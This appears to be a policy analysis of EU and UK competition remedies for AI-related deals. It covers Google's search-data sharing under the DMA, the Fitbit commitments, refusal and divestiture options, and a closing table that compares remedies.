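Google must now remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily tell which queries came from the same person. It must also leave out very long queries and those containing rare terms, such as full names or street addresses. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and query language. If only 400 people in a region searched in Dutch on their phones, Google would have to use a larger region or leave their queries out. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000 people.

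The recipient must also keep the data in a ring-fenced environment and may not link them with other datasets or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and two years of service there, although a company less than two years old can qualify instead if it has raised more than €50 million.

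AI chatbots that offer search qualify to receive the data, but they may use it only to improve their search services. Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models on the data, use it for advertising or consumer profiling, or systematically copy Google's results. This is again data separation, but the obligation falls on Google's rivals. An auditor would find it just as hard to trace what a general model had learned indirectly.

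Google may charge for the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. If preparation cost €10 million once and five companies signed up at the start, each would pay €2 million towards it; with twenty companies, each would pay €500,000. Google had wanted a price based on the value of the data. The Commission was right to refuse, because a value-based price would have let Google charge the most for the records its rivals most needed.

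The Commission also rejected Google's anonymisation method, its three-year limit on access and its exclusion of chatbots. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years and must then rely on what it has built. Fortune's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026) reported Google's complaint about "unfamiliar companies". The complaint has some merit because the people who typed the searches did not choose the recipients. The audits address part of this concern, and Google can ask the Commission to exclude a company on public security grounds.

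The EDPB had commented on the draft in May in a letter from its chair (Talus, 2026). It welcomed several of the technical steps but said its comments were not a general endorsement. It wanted the Commission to make clear that contracts could only reduce the risk that remained after Google had altered the data. It noted that the rules protect only the person who searches, so data protection law still applies to anyone whose name appears in a query.

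The EDPB also warned that admitting AI chatbots would affect how companies reused the data and how they might identify people from it. It had at first understood that recipients could train any AI model on the data, but the final decision bans training general-purpose models. The EDPB stressed that the method might not be sufficient in other legal circumstances. A merger authority should therefore not copy it for heart-rate records, which may be much easier to trace to one person than a short search query.

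### Android and rival assistants

The Fitbit commitments let Google keep a built-in assistant for its own watches. But Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to Android features, and a second decision of 16 July 2026 applies this to AI services. The decision covers 11 features, according to the Commission's companion page, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, as they now start Google's with "Hey Google". The assistant will be able to book a taxi in another app, suggest replies in a chat or answer questions about a place the user recently visited.

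This is close to the rule that an access commitment for an AI assistant would need, because it measures rivals' access against Google's own. The order also requires privacy and security safeguards, which Google and its rivals are likely to disagree about. The order does not cover which assistant people see first.

The DMA's weakness is that it works slowly. Google must begin sharing the improved search data in January 2027, nearly three years after its obligations began, and Android users will see the changes from July 2027. Enforcement is also slow. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to comply or face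 daily penalties, but in October the two sides were still discussing its changes (Stanciuc, *EU says it is in talks with Google over changes*, 2026). Arbitration under the Fitbit commitments should be much quicker.

### AI firms outside the DMA

The Commission had designated seven gatekeepers by the end of 2025: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia or Elon Musk's X, which the Commission decided not to designate in 2024. Article 5(2) therefore did not limit what SpaceX could do with developers' code when it bought Cursor.

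Part of the problem is that the DMA's list of core platform services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no category for AI models or chips. By the end of 2025, the Commission had designated no company for assistants or cloud services, though it had begun to examine Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services that November. Even a designated cloud company would not have to reserve chips for its rivals, since the DMA has no rule about allocating scarce capacity.

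The rules could cover a chatbot as a search engine. The July decision already treats chatbots with search functions as search engines that may receive Google's data, and it allows Google to charge recipients more if they are large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds. An owner whose chatbot receives data on this basis will find it harder to argue that the chatbot is not a search engine when it has to share data.

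The rules also leave gaps for firms that are designated as gatekeepers. Microsoft is a gatekeeper because of Windows and LinkedIn, so Article 5(2) requires it to get consent before combining LinkedIn data with other personal data. But the article would not stop Microsoft from training a speech model only on Nuance's recordings of doctors. The rule covers data moving between services, whereas the competitive gain in an AI deal may come from a single dataset.

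### Refusing the deal

*Merger remedies*, the guidance from Britain's CMA, describes prohibition as having "a low risk of not achieving its intended effect". Prohibition keeps the firms separate, so nobody has to read access logs or test network speeds. The guidance also warns that a remedy becomes less practical if it needs elaborate and intrusive monitoring, which fairly describes Google's commitments on advertising.

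Refusing a deal also deprives customers of its benefits. Suppose a deal would bring customers benefits worth €100 million, but a broken promise would cost them €400 million. If the promise has a 10% chance of failing, clearing the deal is worth €60 million to customers on average. If the chance is 40%, they lose €60 million on average. Refusal is better once the chance exceeds 25%. If the benefits were €300 million, that threshold would be 75%.

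The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, doubts that authorities can make such predictions. In its comments on the Commission's draft merger guidelines, it argues that mergers between firms that do not compete directly are on average neutral or good for competition, and that the evidence on "data moats" is thin and specific to particular industries. That is a reason to ask for evidence about the particular dataset, such as an experiment with and without it. But an average across many industries is weak evidence about a purchase by a company with 90% of a market.

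Blocking a merger can do more harm than allowing it, as an example in the CMA's guidance shows. In 2017 the CMA reviewed a merger of two hospital trusts in Manchester and found that prohibition was the only effective remedy for the loss of competition. It cleared the merger anyway, because prohibition would have denied patients improvements in care that greatly outweighed the harm. An AI company that wanted to combine its model with a hospital supplier's records might make a similar case, but it would have to show that patients would benefit and that a licence could not achieve the same result.

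Refusal does not always stop the firms from working together either. In 2023 the European Commission prohibited the travel site Booking from buying eTraveli, a flight-booking company. Booking had proposed showing its flight customers hotel offers from rivals, but the Commission objected that Booking's subsidiary Kayak would choose and rank them, which would be hard to monitor. Booking already sold flights through eTraveli under a contract, however, and could go on doing so. Similarly, an AI developer barred from buying a startup could license its data or hire its staff. A refusal protects competition best when the buyer needs ownership, for example to control a cloud company's chips.

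### Selling part of the business

Instead of refusing a purchase outright, an authority can let it go ahead but make the buyer sell the part that causes the harm. The CMA looks for the smallest business that can compete on its own. It worries that this business may be too small, that its new owner may be weak, and that it may lose staff or customers before the sale. It adds that merging firms have reasons to make these problems worse, since they will have to compete with whatever they sell.

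Most AI startups would be hard to divide in this way. The model, the engineers and the users depend on one another, and a dataset soon loses value without a product that renews it. However, a company can sell a copy of its data and keep the original. When the news and information companies Thomson and Reuters merged in 2008, they had to sell copies of several financial databases, along with related staff and customers. An authority could likewise ask for a copy of a code dataset. But a copy of medical or fitness records would give a second company the private data of people who had agreed to deal with only one.

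### What studies of past remedies found

Most studies of past merger remedies concern sales of businesses, so they are limited evidence of how often promises fail. In 2005 the Commission's competition department reviewed 96 remedies from 40 of its merger decisions between 1996 and 2000. It judged 57% effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, and could not reach a view on the rest. In a 2017 study of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission found that every sale of a complete, working business had succeeded, but only about 70% of sales of selected assets had.

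Both studies favour clean sales, but neither helps much in judging a ten-year rule about who may read health data. The remedies they cover also predate the AI industry, and the authorities were evaluating their own remedies. More recent research for the European Commission links merging firms and their rivals to patent data, but it measures how mergers affected innovation and markups, not whether remedies worked.

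The CMA's guidance cites one later case that is encouraging for promises about conduct. In 2015 the CMA let the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser buy the K-Y brand on condition that it license the brand in Britain to a competitor for eight years, so that the competitor could build its own brand. The licensee could have taken its profits and left before the licence ended, but it invested in the product and stayed in the market. The remedy gave the licensee the means to compete without further help. Fitbit's Web API promise could have a similar effect if health apps use the ten years to build up their own data, but the advertising ban can't, because it gives rivals nothing they can keep after it ends.

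### New guidelines in Brussels

The Commission's new merger guidelines, adopted on 7 December 2026, include guidance on efficiencies (the benefits of mergers), innovation and foreclosure, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that in the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed and attached no conditions to 95%. So it approved about 4% with conditions, and less than 1% failed to win approval.

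The April 2026 draft of the EU merger guidelines turned the reasoning in the Fitbit case into a general theory of harm called entrenchment. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Draft new EU merger guidelines* traces the theory to the Fitbit and Booking cases. ERT (2026), a lobby group of large European companies, published its comments on a copy of the draft. Under the draft, the merged firm must have strong power in a core market, and the assets it buys must have some connection with that market. The assets must also be important for competing there, for instance because they are scarce, and rivals must lack an effective response. The draft gives data as its example of such an asset and cites Google and Fitbit.

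The draft also treated access to rivals' confidential information as a possible harm, and suggested assessing it with the four measures the Commission applied to Fitbit's data. This could have helped the Commission in a case like UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare. The draft's discussion of AI mostly covered firms that use algorithms to monitor one another's prices, which makes it easier to keep prices high without an agreement.

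Companies designated as gatekeepers under the DMA could not use any of the safe harbours in the EC's draft merger guidelines, including the innovation shield, according to Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). Designation would therefore also affect how the Commission reviews a company's mergers.

The draft made it easier to explain why an AI deal might be harmful, but it had no chapter on remedies. The Commission covers those in a separate notice from 2008, written long before anyone had to decide whether a trained model counts as protected data.

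### A more flexible policy in London

Britain has changed its policy on remedies rather than on harm. The CMA's revised guidance, published on 19 December 2025, removed its presumption against accepting promises about conduct in the first phase of a review. A&O Shearman's *A more flexible approach* reports that these promises must still meet a demanding "clear-cut" standard, which the CMA thinks a sale is more likely to satisfy. The law firm Ashurst expects such promises to play a greater role in future. US agencies have also become more open to remedies, as Baker McKenzie's *Antitrust authorities open path for more merger remedies* (2026) notes.

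Linklaters' *Twenty-ninth Platypus Post* describes promises about conduct as still relatively rare and much of the CMA's practice in 2025 as "vanilla and structural". The CMA finds it easier to rely on such promises in an industry with an expert regulator, such as telecoms, and AI has no equivalent.

The guidance applies the same criteria for an effective remedy to every industry and has no special test for data or AI. Two of its distinctions are still useful in AI deals. Enabling remedies remove obstacles to competition, for instance by giving rivals access to an input, while controlling remedies limit the results of weak competition, for instance through a price cap. The CMA sees more promise in an enabling remedy whose effects outlast it. It also gives the merging firms' own costs much less weight, because they can choose not to merge. By that standard, a ban on training would not be disproportionate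 merely because it made an AI deal less profitable.

A promise can change a firm's incentives. When the CMA cleared the merger between the mobile networks Vodafone and Three, it required the merged company to carry out an eight-year plan to invest in its network. The CMA reasoned that the extra capacity would give the company a strong reason to attract customers with better offers. A buyer of a cloud company could likewise promise to build data centres, but its own AI lab might use all the new chips, so the buyer would also need to reserve a fixed share for outside customers.

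### A promise that events overtook

A change in a company's plans can affect even a carefully supervised promise, as the CMA found with Google's web browser, Chrome. Google had announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow people from one website to another, and would replace them with Google's own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. The CMA feared that rival advertising firms would lose this tracking while Google kept its own. The case concerned abuse of dominance, not a merger, but the design of the commitments resembled Fitbit's.

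In February 2022 the CMA accepted Google's promises to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the privacy regulator in designing replacements for third-party cookies in Chrome, and not discriminate against rivals. Google also agreed to limit its own use of data for advertising once it removed the cookies. In July 2024 it decided to keep the cookies and ask users whether they wanted them, and in April 2025 it dropped that plan too, so the limit never took effect.

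Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments in May 2025. All fifteen companies and organisations that answered the consultation opposed the release, some because Google could change its mind again. The CMA (2025) replied that it had no evidence that Google planned to do so, and released it on 17 October 2025, three years and eight months after accepting the commitments. The same day, Google said it would retire several of the Privacy Sandbox tools.

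The release was reasonable, since the cookies whose loss the CMA had feared were still in use. But the respondents also had a point, because if Google revived its plan, the CMA would have to start again, while Google would already know how it wanted to proceed. The commitments could have been written to take effect again automatically if Google moved to restrict the cookies.

Google's Fitbit commitments are harder to escape because they run for ten years regardless of Google's plans. But fixed terms can become outdated, as the lack of rules on AI training shows. The DMA decision on search data handles this better because the Commission reviews the measures every two years and may reopen the decision if the facts change materially. A merger authority could include both powers in a clearance, as long as it limited them to the harm it had identified. Otherwise, the buyer could not know what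 it was agreeing to.

### The options compared

The table sets the Fitbit commitments beside the alternatives, including conditions with scheduled reviews and an automatic return.

| Option | Coverage | Speed | Duration | Monitoring | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit-style conditions | Any buyer, if an authority can review the deal and accepts the theory of harm | Bind from clearance, 13 months after signing for Fitbit | Ten years, or up to twenty for the advertising ban | Trustee audits every six months, with unpublished reports | Harm to rivals if nobody detects a breach |
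| DMA rules | Designated gatekeepers, with or without a deal | Improved search data nearly three years after the duty began | No end date while the company is a gatekeeper | The Commission, and yearly audits of companies that receive search data | Long disputes, and some privacy risk from sharing |
| Refusal | Any deal an authority can review | Immediate | Normally ten years in Britain | Very little | The deal's benefits, and the risk of losing in court |
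| Sale of a business or a copy of data | Deals with a part that can compete on its own | Usually some months | Permanent, though data become outdated | Mostly until the sale is complete | A weak purchaser, or private data in more hands |
| Conditions with reviews and automatic return | Same as Fitbit-style conditions | Bind from clearance | Fixed term, with changes if the facts change | Trustee audits, training records and a review every two years | More work for the authority and less certainty for the buyer |
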